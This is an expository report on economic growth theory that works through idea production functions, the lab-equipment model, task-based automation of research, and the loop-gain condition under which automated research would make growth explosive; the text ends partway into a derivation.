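# Accumulable research inputs and the threshold for explosive growth under automated research

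## Ideas, diminishing returns and the ways an economy can grow

Economic growth is the rise over time in the goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States, income per person has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years, and economists attribute the lasting part of that growth to new ideas, such as better designs, methods, medicines and programs. Almost all of those ideas came from people. An input is accumulable if its stock grows when output grows. Machines and computer chips are accumulable because a richer country can buy more of them, but human labour in modern economies is not, because people don't raise more children as their country gets richer. If machines did the research, research would run on an accumulable input, so extra output would lead to more ideas, which would raise output again. This loop could make growth speed up without limit or add only a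 little to ordinary growth, depending on conditions that a few equations can describe.

### Output and ideas

Growth theory usually starts from a production function, an equation that links what an economy uses to what it makes:

Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α)

Here Y is yearly output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is the number of workers, and A is productivity, meaning how much output the economy gets from a given K and L. The exponents α and 1−α are the weights of capital and labour. With α at about one third, a common value for rich countries, doubling the capital stock with A and L fixed raises output by only 26%. Doubling it again adds another 26%, but by then four times as many machines are wearing out as at the start. Investment alone therefore cannot keep growth going, because eventually all of a country's saving goes into replacing old machines.

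Doubling capital and labour together doubles output. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the standard argument that a second factory with identical land, machines and workers would produce as much as the first. Nobody has to reinvent the product, because the second factory can use the same blueprint. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else. The example in Jones (2019) is oral rehydration therapy, a solution of minerals, salts and sugar that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Each child needs a separate dose, but the same formula can be used for any number of children.

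The nonrivalry of ideas produces increasing returns. Doubling capital and labour doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it. Paul Romer built a theory of growth on this point in 1990 and later shared a Nobel prize for it. A million workers need a million computers but only one spreadsheet program, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, not on ideas per head. A bigger population that includes more inventors can therefore make everybody richer.

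Capital still amplifies whatever ideas contribute. When A rises, output rises, people invest part of the gain, and the new capital raises output further. In steady growth K grows at the same rate as Y, so with a fixed number of workers the production function gives

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of Y,

which rearranges to growth of Y = growth of A / (1−α). With α at one third, 1% growth in A becomes 1.5% growth in output.

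### What research adds

The second equation, the idea production function, describes where A comes from:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

The left side is the yearly addition to A, and R is the research input, for now the number of researchers. A constant in front would set the units, but nothing below depends on it. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A as R^λ / A^β.

The parallelisation parameter λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when more research goes on at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the flow of ideas. At λ = 0.5, they produce only about 1.4 times the flow, perhaps because rival laboratories chase the same discovery.

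The parameter β measures how much harder ideas become to find as A rises. If A is 100 and researchers add 2 units this year, A grows by 2%. Once A reaches 200, the growth that the same number of researchers can achieve depends on β. If β is 0, A still grows by 2% a year, or 4 units. If β is 1, they still add 2 units a year, so growth falls to 1%. If β is 3, growth falls by a factor of eight to 0.25%, and the yearly addition shrinks to half a unit. Many papers write the exponent 1−β as φ, so a negative φ corresponds to a β above 1.

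Earlier discoveries, such as computers, lower β by helping researchers. β rises because people find the easy ideas first, and because each generation of scientists has more to learn before it can contribute. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, suggest that machines might escape this growing burden of learning, since an AI could absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can. The easy ideas would presumably still be found first, because searching better does not change which ideas exist.

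There is good evidence that β is above zero. The density of transistors on computer chips grew at a steady 35% or so a year for about four decades from 1971, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. Jones points out that if β were zero, the growth rate should have risen with the effort. The US economy as a whole shows a similar pattern. Research effort has grown many times over since the 1930s, while productivity growth has been flat or falling.

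Long-run growth depends on the two parameters only through their ratio, r = λ/β, the returns to research. If A doubles, keeping the same growth rate requires R^λ to rise by as much as A^β did, so the research input must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r). This factor is 2 when r is 1, 4 when r is one half, and about 1.4 when r is 2. Conversely, a sustained 1% rise in research input eventually raises A by r%. Estimates of r vary widely between fields.

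### Why growth came to rest on population

In 1995 Charles Jones used an idea production function of this kind to work out what steady growth requires. The growth rate of A is R^λ / A^β, and a fraction stays constant only if its top and bottom grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of researchers and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Setting the two equal gives

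growth of A = r × growth of researchers.

If r is one half, a research workforce growing at 2% a year sustains 1% annual growth in A. This constant-rate growth is called balanced growth, and the economy tends back towards it. If A were growing at 3%, the difficulty of finding ideas would rise faster than the research effort, and growth would slow. β determines how quickly this happens, so two economies with the same r can approach the same long-run growth rate at very different speeds. For an economy growing at 2% with a sustainable rate of 1%, Jones calculates that closing half the gap takes 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1, and about 200 years if β is 0.2.

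The number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a while, as a country moves a larger share of its workforce into research, but that share can never exceed 100%. Better education can't substitute for more researchers indefinitely either, because lifespan limits years of schooling. Long-run growth therefore depends on population growth. Economists call models with this property semi-endogenous because research within the model produces growth, but the long-run rate depends on a population growth rate set outside it.

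Even so, population growth explains only a small part of the growth in US income per person since 1950. Of the 2% annual growth, Jones attributes roughly 0.5 percentage points to longer schooling, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.3 to a better allocation of talent and resources, 0.7 to a rising share of workers in research, and 0.3 to population growth. The figure for better allocation is tentative, and the split between the last two depends on his assumption that the returns to research are one third. (He also defines A so that it multiplies labour alone, which means A includes the amplifying effect of capital.) Every source except population growth has a ceiling, and once the others reach theirs, only the 0.3% a year from population growth remains.

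Even that may be optimistic. Women in high-income countries had 1.7 children on average in 2015–2020, and a stable population needs slightly more than two. If the number of researchers shrinks at a constant rate, A approaches a ceiling. Under Jones's formula with λ = 1 and β = 3, if A grows at 1% today and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, A can rise by at most another 59%.

### Fading, steady and explosive growth

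Now hold the number of researchers fixed. The yearly addition to A is then proportional to A^(1−β), and each percentage gain comes more slowly than the last. But if research input itself rises whenever A rises, the extra research offsets some of the growing difficulty, and may more than offset it. A single number ε can stand for the net result:

dA/dt = A^(1+ε)

The growth rate of A is now A^ε. With fixed researchers ε equals −β, and a response of research to productivity pushes it up from there. Moving the A terms to one side and integrating from a starting value A0 gives, for any ε other than zero,

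A(t) = [A0^(−ε) − ε·t]^(−1/ε).

When ε is negative the bracket keeps getting larger. A rises for ever, but its growth rate sinks towards zero; Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, call this power-functional growth. When ε is exactly zero the growth rate never changes, which is ordinary exponential growth. A positive ε makes the bracket shrink, and it reaches zero at the date

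t* = 1 / (ε · A0^ε).

At that date A is infinite. Since A0^ε is the initial growth rate, the waiting time is 1/(ε × initial growth rate). An economy that starts at 2% a year with ε = 0.5 reaches that date after 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years. The table follows three economies that start at 2%. Each cell gives the growth rate of A, then its level as a multiple of the starting level.

| Year | ε = −0.5 | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 |
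|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2%; 1 | 2%; 1 | 2%; 1 |
| 50 | 1.3%; 2.3 | 2%; 2.7 | 4%; 4 |
| 75 | 1.1%; 3.1 | 2%; 4.5 | 8%; 16 |
| 90 | 1.1%; 3.6 | 2%; 6.0 | 20%; 100 |
| 99 | 1.0%; 4.0 | 2%; 7.2 | 200%; 10,000 |

In the last column, the growth rate takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5. For the first few decades, this would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary period of strong growth. The explosion can also be far off even when ε is positive. At ε = 0.05, the same economy would take a thousand years to reach it.

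Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of growth explosion. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the right-hand column. Explosive growth in this report means Type II, which is also called hyperbolic growth or a finite-time singularity. In a Type I explosion, or accelerating growth, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. No value of ε produces Type I, because the one-variable equation gives constant growth when ε is zero and a singularity whenever ε is positive.

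Type I does appear in a slightly different economy. Suppose machines can do all the work of making goods, so that Y = A·K, while A improves at a steady 2% a year for reasons outside the model. If each unit of capital produces half its own value in output every year and the economy invests a fifth of output, then capital grows by 10% a year, ignoring wear and tear. After 35 years A has doubled and capital grows by 20% a year, and 35 years later by 40%. These rates are enormous, but they never become infinite. Unlike in Type II, faster output growth does not make A improve faster.

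### When people were an accumulable input

Something close to the explosive case may already have happened, with people in the role that machines might play in future. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) assumes that available technology limits how many people the land can feed, and that each person has the same chance of inventing something. A larger population then leads to faster technical progress, which lets the population grow faster, so the growth rate of population is proportional to its size. This is the equation above with ε = 1.

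The historical record roughly fits the idea. In the estimates Kremer collects, the world's population was about 1 million in 300,000 BC and growing by 0.0004% a year. It was 170 million and growing by 0.06% a year in the year 1, and 1.6 billion and growing by 0.8% a year in 1900. Across all 37 periods, each additional billion people is associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth. The fit is loose in places. For example, the population of 14 million in 3000 BC was growing slightly faster than the 170 million of the year 1. The numbers before 200 BC also rest on archaeology, but Kremer gets similar results from the later data alone. Kremer also finds that among societies isolated from one another, those that started with more people progressed faster.

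Kremer also recounts how three electrical engineers fitted a curve like this in 1960 and extrapolated it to an infinite human population on Friday 13 November 2026, presumably as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has slowed since. A growth model must have stopped applying by the time it reaches infinity, because something it leaves out, such as a physical limit, has become important. The model is useful for the years before then, when growth may rise a long way. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, therefore counts any growth of world output above 30% a year as explosive, whether or not the underlying model has a singularity.

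Population stopped rising in step with output when families began to respond differently to higher incomes. For most of history, extra output meant extra food, more children survived, and population grew until income per person was back near its old level, so labour accumulated along with capital and technology. But population takes time to catch up with technology, and as progress sped up, incomes crept upwards. Past a certain income, people began to have fewer children, probably in part because schooling lasted longer and higher wages meant that parents gave up more income to spend time raising children. Davidson dates this shift, known as the demographic transition, to around 1880. World output growth had passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900; since then, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate. Other explanations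 for this levelling-off are possible, but the model would predict it once extra output stopped producing extra people and only capital and technology still accumulated.

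## Research paid for with output: the lab-equipment model

Besides paying people, laboratories buy microscopes, chemicals, computers and electricity, and a richer country can buy more of those even if its population stays the same. So part of the loop from output to research survived the demographic transition. Economists usually describe that part with the lab-equipment model, in which a country buys research with its output, much as it buys roads.

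### Which research inputs accumulate

Suppose output doubles permanently and the economy keeps spending the same share of it on some input, so spending on the input doubles too. The input is fully accumulable if its quantity eventually doubles, and not accumulable at all if its quantity stays the same and its price doubles instead. Many inputs fall in between. The lecture notes *An Origin of Sustained Growth* make the same distinction with the terms "reproducible" and "scarce".

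Researchers fail this test because if every laboratory doubles its payroll budget, the laboratories bid against one another for the same people and pay goes up. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) gives figures for the United States from 1968 to 2019. Real spending on research and development (R&D) grew by 3.3% a year, or more than fivefold in total, while the number of researchers grew by 2.1% a year and did not quite triple. Researchers' pay rose by about 0.8% a year, which accounts for much of the gap. The number of researchers grew because the population grew and workers moved into research, not because output produced more people.

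Laboratory instruments pass the test for an accumulable input because sustained spending increases their stock. Growiec and colleagues count everything from researchers' computers to the Large Hadron Collider as research capital, and assume that 15% of it wears out each year. At that rate, if yearly purchases double permanently, the stock grows towards twice its old size, with half of the increase coming in a little over four years. Computer chips also pass, but their supply responds more slowly to a jump in demand because manufacturers have to build factories first. The price may rise for a few years before the quantity catches up, so the test has to allow for that delay.

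Energy is a flow, so the relevant quantity is the yearly supply. Groth (2015), in *The lab-equipment model*, classes energy and materials as intermediate goods, which producers make and then use up in a single round of production. A country can accumulate power stations and solar panels like other machines, but it can't accumulate fuel deposits or land, so energy is accumulable only while its supply can grow without being limited by them.

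Data is the most mixed case. Telescope images, simulation results and measurements from automated experiments increase with the equipment that produces them, while medical trial data and records of what people write or buy depend on population. Data is also nonrival, like an idea.

### Rivera-Batiz and Romer's two kinds of research

In *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth* (1990; journal version 1991), Rivera-Batiz and Romer asked whether trade between similar countries could permanently raise growth. The answer depended on which inputs research uses, so they worked through two versions of their model. In the "knowledge-driven" version, research uses only skilled people and the stock of existing designs. In the lab-equipment version, research uses the same inputs as manufacturing, in the same proportions: skilled people, other workers, and capital goods such as personal computers and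 oscilloscopes.

Because research uses the same mix of people and machines as goods production, giving up one unit of goods frees exactly the people and machines needed to produce a fixed number of new designs, however much research is already under way. Each design therefore requires giving up the same amount of goods. These goods represent the people and machines that would otherwise have made them, and laboratories don't use the finished goods themselves. Groth presents a version in which research labs have no workers and turn goods into inventions, and explains that this simplifies the notation. Giving each laboratory its own staff and equipment would not change the conclusions.

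In the idea production function, R now means yearly research spending in real terms instead of a number of people. Rivera-Batiz and Romer also make two strong simplifications. They assume that doubling research spending doubles the flow of designs, so λ is 1, and that earlier designs help researchers only by giving them better equipment, not knowledge to build on. They expected the first assumption to be wrong in practice, because laboratories duplicate one another's work, and they did not think either version described research completely. The derivation below keeps their idea of buying research with goods but leaves λ and β free.

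### Growth when research takes a fixed share of output

Let research spending be a fixed share s of output, so that R = sY. The growth rate of A is then (sY)^λ / A^β. By the same reasoning as in the labour-only case, steady growth requires

growth of A = r × growth of Y.

The difference from the labour-only model is that output has replaced the number of researchers on the right. Output in turn depends on A. If the population and workforce grow at rate n, and capital grows as fast as output, the production function gives

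growth of Y = growth of A / (1−α) + n.

Putting the first equation into the second and collecting terms gives

growth of Y = n / (1 − G), where G = r / (1−α).

G is the loop gain. A 1% rise in output raises research spending by 1%, which eventually raises A by r%. Once investment has caught up, this raises output by a further r/(1−α)%. Subtracting n from output growth gives growth in output per head of n × G/(1−G), compared with n × G if research used only labour.

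With r = 0.32, a labour share of 0.6 and population growth of 1% a year, G is about 0.53. If research uses only labour, A grows by 0.32% a year and output per head by 0.53%. With lab equipment, A grows by 0.69%, total output by 2.14% and output per head by 1.14%. The feedback from output to research roughly doubles growth per head, but its effect is limited because each round is smaller than the last. Population growth of 1% raises output by 1%. The extra research this pays for adds 0.53%, the research paid for by that 0.53% adds 0.28%, and the following rounds add 0.15%, 0.08% and so on. The rounds after the initial 1% sum to 1.14%, which is the growth in output per head.

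The sum is finite only if G is below 1, that is, if r is smaller than the labour share. Just below that limit, small changes in r greatly change long-run growth, as the table shows for the same labour share and population growth.

| r | G | Growth per head, labour-only research | Growth per head, lab equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.17% | 0.20% |
| 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.53% | 1.14% |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.83% | 5% |
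| 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.92% | 11% |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1% | no constant rate |

At r = 0.6, each round adds as much as the one before, so the sum diverges. Above 0.6, the formula gives a negative growth rate, which is impossible because A never falls in this model. No balanced growth path exists there, and growth explodes, though showing that it explodes takes a separate argument.

These are long-run rates, which the economy may take a very long time to reach. Suppose the country in the example had settled on the labour-only path and then switched to buying research with goods. With λ = 1, and capital keeping pace with output, the growth rate of A would take about 115 years to rise halfway from 0.32% to 0.69%.

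Below the limit, the loop multiplies population growth but can't replace it. If n is zero, the formula gives zero long-run growth, and growth fades as it does with a fixed number of researchers, but more slowly. The research share s does not appear in the formula, so a country that doubles s grows faster for a time and becomes permanently richer, but its long-run growth rate is unchanged. Jones gets the same result for labour-only research, whether resources are split by a fixed rule or optimally, and notes that his results carry over to the lab-equipment approach apart from some technicalities. Fixing the share is therefore fairly harmless here, though it would matter if rewards for inventing weakened as the economy grew and the research share kept shrinking.

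### The original model sits on the boundary

Rivera-Batiz and Romer's own model has a loop gain of exactly 1. In it, A is proportional to N^(1−α), where N is the number of designs. Each design always costs the same amount of goods, so N can grow at a steady percentage rate only if research spending grows at the same rate. A sustained 1% rise in spending therefore raises N by 1% and A by (1−α)%, so r equals 1−α, the labour share.

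Rivera-Batiz and Romer also hold the number of workers fixed. The growth formula then becomes zero divided by zero, which is consistent with any constant growth rate. Saving and the cost of inventing determine the actual rate, and in this one case a larger research share raises growth permanently. So does a larger population. If two identical countries merge, each design has twice as many potential users, so inventing becomes more profitable and growth rises permanently. If the population kept growing, the growth rate would keep rising with it. They mention that growing inputs would make growth rates vary over time, but set the case aside because it is harder to solve.

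Groth traces the steady growth in this model to constant returns to producible inputs. With the number of workers fixed, doubling both the goods used as inputs and the number of designs exactly doubles output. Groth calls this a "hidden" knife-edge condition because the model's setup doesn't draw attention to it. If returns are slightly lower, growth fades when the population is constant, and if they are slightly higher, growth explodes.

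A gain of exactly 1 does not fit history very well. Rivera-Batiz and Romer acknowledge that growth rates have risen over time, but by much less than either version of their model would imply given the increase in people and skills. They suggest that duplicated research is part of the reason, which in the notation here means a λ below 1 and so a lower r.

### Why goods and machines have the same threshold

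Suppose instead that machines did all the research, so that R was a fixed share of the capital stock K. The threshold for explosive growth would be the same as in an economy that buys research with goods, even though people help to make goods and people don't accumulate. In steady growth, K and output Y grow at the same rate, so research also grows at that rate whether it is a fixed share of K or of Y.

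If the number of workers is fixed, the labour share is 0.6 and A rises by 1%, the capital stock is 1.67% larger once investment has caught up. Research done by machines therefore gets 1.67% more input. Research bought with goods also gets 1.67% more, because the higher A raises the output of existing workers and machines by 1%, and the extra capital, with its weight of 0.4, adds another 0.67%. The fixed number of workers limits the supply of machines as well as the supply of goods, because machines are goods made partly by people.

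This depends on general productivity improving research inputs as much as it improves factories. If laboratories used the same mix of people and machines as factories, but a rise in A did not make that mix more effective, a 1% rise in A would increase research input by only 0.67%, through extra capital. At r = 0.32, the loop gain would fall from 0.53 to 0.21. Describing research as a purchase of goods therefore assumes both that research uses capital about as heavily as the rest of the economy does and that progress elsewhere makes laboratories more productive too.

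### Research budgets

The first claim can be tested against company accounts. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company*, a table from the US government's science statistics centre, breaks down the $608 billion that companies spent on their own research in 2022. The staff column below includes wages, benefits, payment in shares and the cost of temporary workers.

| Industry | Staff | Equipment, materials, rent and depreciation | Everything else |
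|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| Pharmaceuticals and medicines | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| Semiconductors and other electronic components | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Software publishers | 80% | 5% | 14% |

Staff costs made up a smaller share, 61%, of the $86 billion of research that companies performed and others paid for in 2023, according to NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for by others and performed by the company*.

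The 13% for equipment and similar costs probably understates what accumulable inputs contribute. "Everything else" includes bought-in services and a large unspecified remainder, and some of that money must pay for other firms' machines. The accounts also include depreciation on research equipment but not the return its owners expect on their investment. Companies are also adding to their research assets. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* puts their 2023 purchases of buildings, equipment and other long-lived research assets at $38 billion, against about $27 billion of depreciation on existing assets.

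The lab-equipment model predicts the same wage share in research as in the rest of the economy, about 60% in the example above, while the labour-only model predicts 100%. A staff share of 69% is therefore not strong support for the labour-only model. By this measure, US company research as a whole is closer to the lab-equipment model, and software is somewhere between the two.

The second claim is important but harder to check, because the growth rate of research input depends on how it is measured. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) divides R&D spending by the wage, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. In a steadily growing lab-equipment economy, research input measured in goods grows as fast as total output. But wages rise as fast as output per head, so the paper's measure grows only as fast as the population.

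Measuring research input in people gives a different value of r from measuring it in goods, even for the same history. In the worked example, A grows by 0.69% a year, the population by 1% and output by 2.14%, so r is 0.69 if research is measured in people and 0.32 if it is measured in goods. Both values fit past growth equally well, but their predictions differ if machines take over all the research. The first implies a loop gain of 0.69/0.6, or 1.14, which is past the threshold, while the second implies that the loop gain stays at 0.53. An estimate of r is therefore safe to use only with the measure of research input that produced it.

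Evidence on whether researchers become more productive as the economy does would help to choose between the two descriptions. Growiec and colleagues, who think both are too narrow, estimate that the productivity of US research labour rose by about 1% a year between 1968 and 2019, slightly faster than researchers' pay. The lab-equipment model would predict roughly this. But they measure research results by patent applications, and they accept that firms may have become more willing to patent their inventions, or that the average patent may have become less valuable. In either case, some of the measured gain would not reflect higher research productivity.

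## Replacing researchers' tasks with machines

In most laboratories, machines do some of the research and people do the rest. The strength of the feedback from output to research depends on how the work is divided. Economists usually analyse this division with a task model, which treats production as a list of tasks and automation as the transfer of a task from people to machines.

### Zeira's task model

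The best-known version comes from Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, which set out to explain why only highly productive countries adopt some labour-saving machines. (The idea is older. Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit the first task model to Champernowne in 1961.) Aghion and colleagues reduce it to a few lines, which are easiest to follow with ten equally important tasks:

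Y = A · X1^0.1 · X2^0.1 · … · X10^0.1

X1 is the amount of the first task that gets done, X2 the amount of the second, and so on. One worker can do one unit of any task. Once someone has invented a machine for a task, one unit of capital can do a unit of it instead.

Suppose machines do three of the ten tasks. Since all tasks count equally, output is highest when firms spread their machines evenly over those three and their workers evenly over the other seven. Each automated task then gets K/3 units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/7 workers. Three tasks with an exponent of 0.1 each combine into an exponent of 0.3, and seven combine into 0.7:

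Y = A · (K/3)^0.3 · (L/7)^0.7

The 3 and the 7 inside the brackets only contribute a constant of about 0.18, so

Y = 0.18 · A · K^0.3 · L^0.7

This is the ordinary production function with α = 0.3. The exponent on capital is the share of tasks that machines do.

The result holds only when the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, equals 1. This elasticity measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ = 1, doubling any one of the ten tasks raises output by 7%, no matter how much of it the economy already does, and a change in a task's price doesn't change its share of total spending.

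Now suppose someone invents a machine for a fourth task. If firms use it, the exponents become 0.4 and 0.6. With A = 1, 70 workers and 300 machines, output rises from 20.0 to 24.6. With only 30 machines, giving them the whole task would lower output from 10 to 9.8, so firms would leave it to people. In general, according to Trammell and Korinek, firms use machines alone for every automatable task only if there is at least as much capital per automatable task as labour per remaining task. The automated share therefore has to count only tasks that machines actually do.

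Automation can lead to further automation by raising wages. In the example with 300 machines, labour's share of income falls from 70% to 60%, but total wages still rise by about 5% because workers move to the remaining tasks, each of which becomes more valuable. Higher wages then make it worthwhile to use machines for tasks where they were previously too expensive. *Machines as Engines of Growth* (Zeira, 2006) bases a theory of industrialisation on this feedback. In that model, growth can continue for ever in a productive economy, but it stalls in an unproductive one because wages never rise enough to justify adding more machines.

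The σ = 1 model does not fit the history of automation well. If A grows at 1% a year, output per head grows at 1.43% with three automated tasks and 1.67% with four. Two centuries of automation should therefore have steadily raised both growth and capital's share of income, but both were fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues discuss two possible explanations, that new human tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones and that σ is below 1. The σ = 1 model is still useful for calculating the effect of a given amount of further automation.

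### The exponents after further automation

In goods production, machines already have a weight of α. If they take over a share f_Y of the tasks that people still do, labour's weight falls to

(1−α)(1−f_Y)

and capital gets the rest. In the ten-task economy, the fourth task is one of seven that people were doing, so f_Y is 1/7 and labour's weight falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6.

For research, the starting point is the labour-only model, in which machines have no weight at all. If M is the quantity of machines in research and H the number of human researchers, automating a share f_A of research tasks gives, apart from a constant,

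R = M^f_A · H^(1−f_A)

Capital's weight in research rises from zero to f_A. A 1% increase in machines now raises research input by f_A% and the flow of new ideas by λ × f_A%. When f_A is 1, machines do all the research.

Automating goods production and automating research affect growth differently. The table uses a labour share of 0.6, r of one third and population growth of 1% a year, with machines in research growing as fast as output.

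| Further automation | Long-run growth of A | Long-run growth of output per head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0.56% |
| Half of human tasks in goods | 0.33% | 1.11% |
| Half of tasks in research | 0.46% | 0.77% |
| Both | 0.75% | 2.5% |

Automating goods production doubles the eventual effect of a 1% rise in A on output, from 1.7% to 3.3%, but does not make ideas arrive any faster in the long run. Automating research makes A itself grow faster, because research then grows partly with the capital stock. Both strengthen the same loop from ideas to output to research, so together they add far more to growth than the sum of their separate effects, and with enough automation no steady growth rate exists.

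Trammell and Korinek expect machines that can do all the work of making goods to raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. They think fully automating research alone is more likely than automating goods production to have only a moderate effect on long-run growth, but also more likely to have an extremely explosive one.

### A single rise in research automation

Aghion and colleagues model a single, permanent rise in the automated share of research. To isolate its effect, they assume people make goods without machines, so capital matters only in research. The result depends on σ. In the table, the automated share rises from a quarter to a half and the population grows at 1% a year. The arrows show long-run growth of A before and after the rise.

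| σ | What limits research in the long run | r = 1/3 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Researchers | 0.33% → 0.33% | 1.2% → 1.2% |
| 1 | Researchers and machines | 0.36% → 0.40% | 1.7% → 3.0% |
| 2 | Machines | 0.50% → 0.50% | explosive → explosive |

At σ = 0.5, research works like a series of steps done one after another, so the total time is the sum of the times for each step. As machines become plentiful, the automated steps take almost no time. Automating half the steps doubles the speed of research, and letting researchers concentrate on the other half doubles it again, for a fourfold increase. Automating a quarter of the steps multiplies the speed by 1.78, so going from a quarter to a half multiplies it by 2.25. If r is one third, this 2.25-fold increase leaves A 31% higher than it would otherwise have been. But research input still grows only as fast as the number of researchers,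 so long-run growth returns to its old rate unless β is zero, in which case it stays higher.

At σ = 1, more machines can always make up for a shortage of researchers, though it takes ever more of them. Automation permanently raises capital's weight in research, and because capital grows faster than the population, long-run growth rises. The increase is small when r is one third and large when r is 1.2.

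When σ is above 1, research in the long run depends almost entirely on the more plentiful input, which is capital. Machines that can do only a few research tasks at first will eventually account for nearly all research, because their number keeps growing. Further automation therefore makes no difference to the long-run growth rate. Aghion and colleagues conclude that capital accumulation alone would then make growth explode "under fairly general conditions", and they take this as one reason to think σ is below 1.

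Those conditions still exclude some plausible cases. Their explosive example sets λ at 1 and β below 1, so r is above 1. If r is one third, growth settles at a steady rate even when machines do all the research, because a high σ removes the need for researchers but doesn't make ideas easier to find. Trammell and Korinek calculate that fully automating research at that value of r raises the growth rate of A only from a third to a half of population growth, which is the 0.50% in the table.

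The analysis so far covers a single rise in automation. If machines take over more research tasks every year, even an economy with σ below 1 gets a new one-off gain each year, and these gains can raise its growth rate for as long as the automation continues.

### Better machines and newly automated tasks

Making computers faster is a different kind of progress from making them do new tasks. In the ten-task economy with three automated tasks, making machines twice as good raises output by 23%, the same as doubling their number. The exponent on capital stays at 0.3 and changes only if machines take over a fourth task.

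Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much each contributed to past growth. In their model, firms switch a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch brings no immediate gain. (Output jumped at once with the fourth task above because machines were already plentiful when someone invented a way to use them for it.) The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do, by 3 percentage points a year or more on Jones and Tonetti's estimate.

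Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines and people had improved just as they did. Productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower. When the set of automated tasks is fixed, the tasks that people still do soon limit the gains from better machines. The exact figure is uncertain because it depends on σ being below 1 and on automation dates that Jones and Tonetti got from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic". But their model gives reason to expect a large gap between the gains from automating more tasks and the gains from improving machines on tasks already automated.

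In research, a new AI model that does the same tasks faster increases M, while one that takes over the design of experiments increases f_A. A single release may do both. Benjamin Jones (2025), one of Aghion's co-authors, likewise separates three influences on the pace of research: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of bottlenecks.

### Shares of tasks, hours and costs

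If a laboratory has ten equal tasks and identical workers, automating three tasks removes 30% of the tasks, the hours people work and the cost. Real tasks are unequal, so these shares can differ. Suppose one of the ten tasks, preparing samples, takes up 40% of staff hours but only 25% of the wage bill because junior staff do it. Automating it removes 10% of the tasks, 40% of the hours and 25% of the cost. The exponent on machines is then 0.25, because at σ = 1 a task's weight equals its share of cost.

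Jobs are harder still to convert into tasks. Nakamura and Zeira give the example of taxi drivers, who drive, make commitments to passengers and collect fares. A self-driving car automates only the driving, but the driver may lose the whole job.

It also matters that the shares are measured before automation, because afterwards the laboratory's staff spend all their working hours on tasks that machines don't do, whether machines have taken over 5% of the old work or 50%. Cost shares stay informative after automation if σ is 1, but not if it is lower, because spending on the automated tasks then shrinks as machines get cheaper. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues with σ below 1, the automated share of tasks approaches 100% while capital's share of income levels off at about a third.

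### What an automated share of 13% means

Growth models with automated research often give results as small percentages. For example, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) simulates an economy that reaches a singularity within six years of automating all of software research and just 5% of other sectors. Someone who reads that growth explodes at f = 13% might see how widely AI tools have spread and conclude that the economy passed that point long ago.

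But f starts at zero on the date the model begins, however much machines were already doing. Computers had taken over typing, library searches and much of data analysis long before current AI systems existed, and other machines were sequencing genomes. All of that is part of the starting point. An f of 13% means that machines have taken over 13%, weighted by cost, of the work people were still doing when the model begins.

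So the 13% of US company research budgets that goes on equipment and similar costs does not count towards f. If equipment started with a weight of 13% and machines then took over 13% of the human work, the combined weight of equipment and machines would be 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.13, or about 24%. Starting f at zero also leaves out any feedback from equipment that laboratories already had, unless the estimate of r accounts for it.

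Surveys of AI use usually measure the share of researchers who use AI rather than f, the share of their work it has taken over. If every researcher in a laboratory uses a chatbot daily, a survey will show 100% use. But f is only 5% if the chatbot has taken over a twentieth of their work and they do the rest themselves, with or without its advice.

Surveys based on lists of tasks come closer, but the lists go out of date. Trammell and Korinek warn against extrapolating from the automation of tasks in O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations, because new and often more complex tasks keep appearing. If machines do three of ten listed tasks, but researchers have since taken on two more of equal weight, such as writing instructions for AI systems and checking their results, the automated share is 25%, not 30%.

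Reports of time saved may be the most useful if they separate work that a machine now does from work that people do faster with its help. The savings would still need to be weighted by pay and measured from the model's starting date.

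## The condition for explosive growth

The lab-equipment model has no constant growth rate when the loop gain G is above 1. That alone does not prove that growth explodes, because growth could keep accelerating and still be finite at every date. The automated shares f_Y and f_A let us write G for an economy in which people and machines share the work. We can then prove that output reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when G is above 1.

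### A short derivation

Hold the numbers of workers and human researchers fixed, and let laboratories use a fixed share of the capital stock. Leaving out constants, the idea production function becomes

growth of A = K^(λ·f_A) / A^β.

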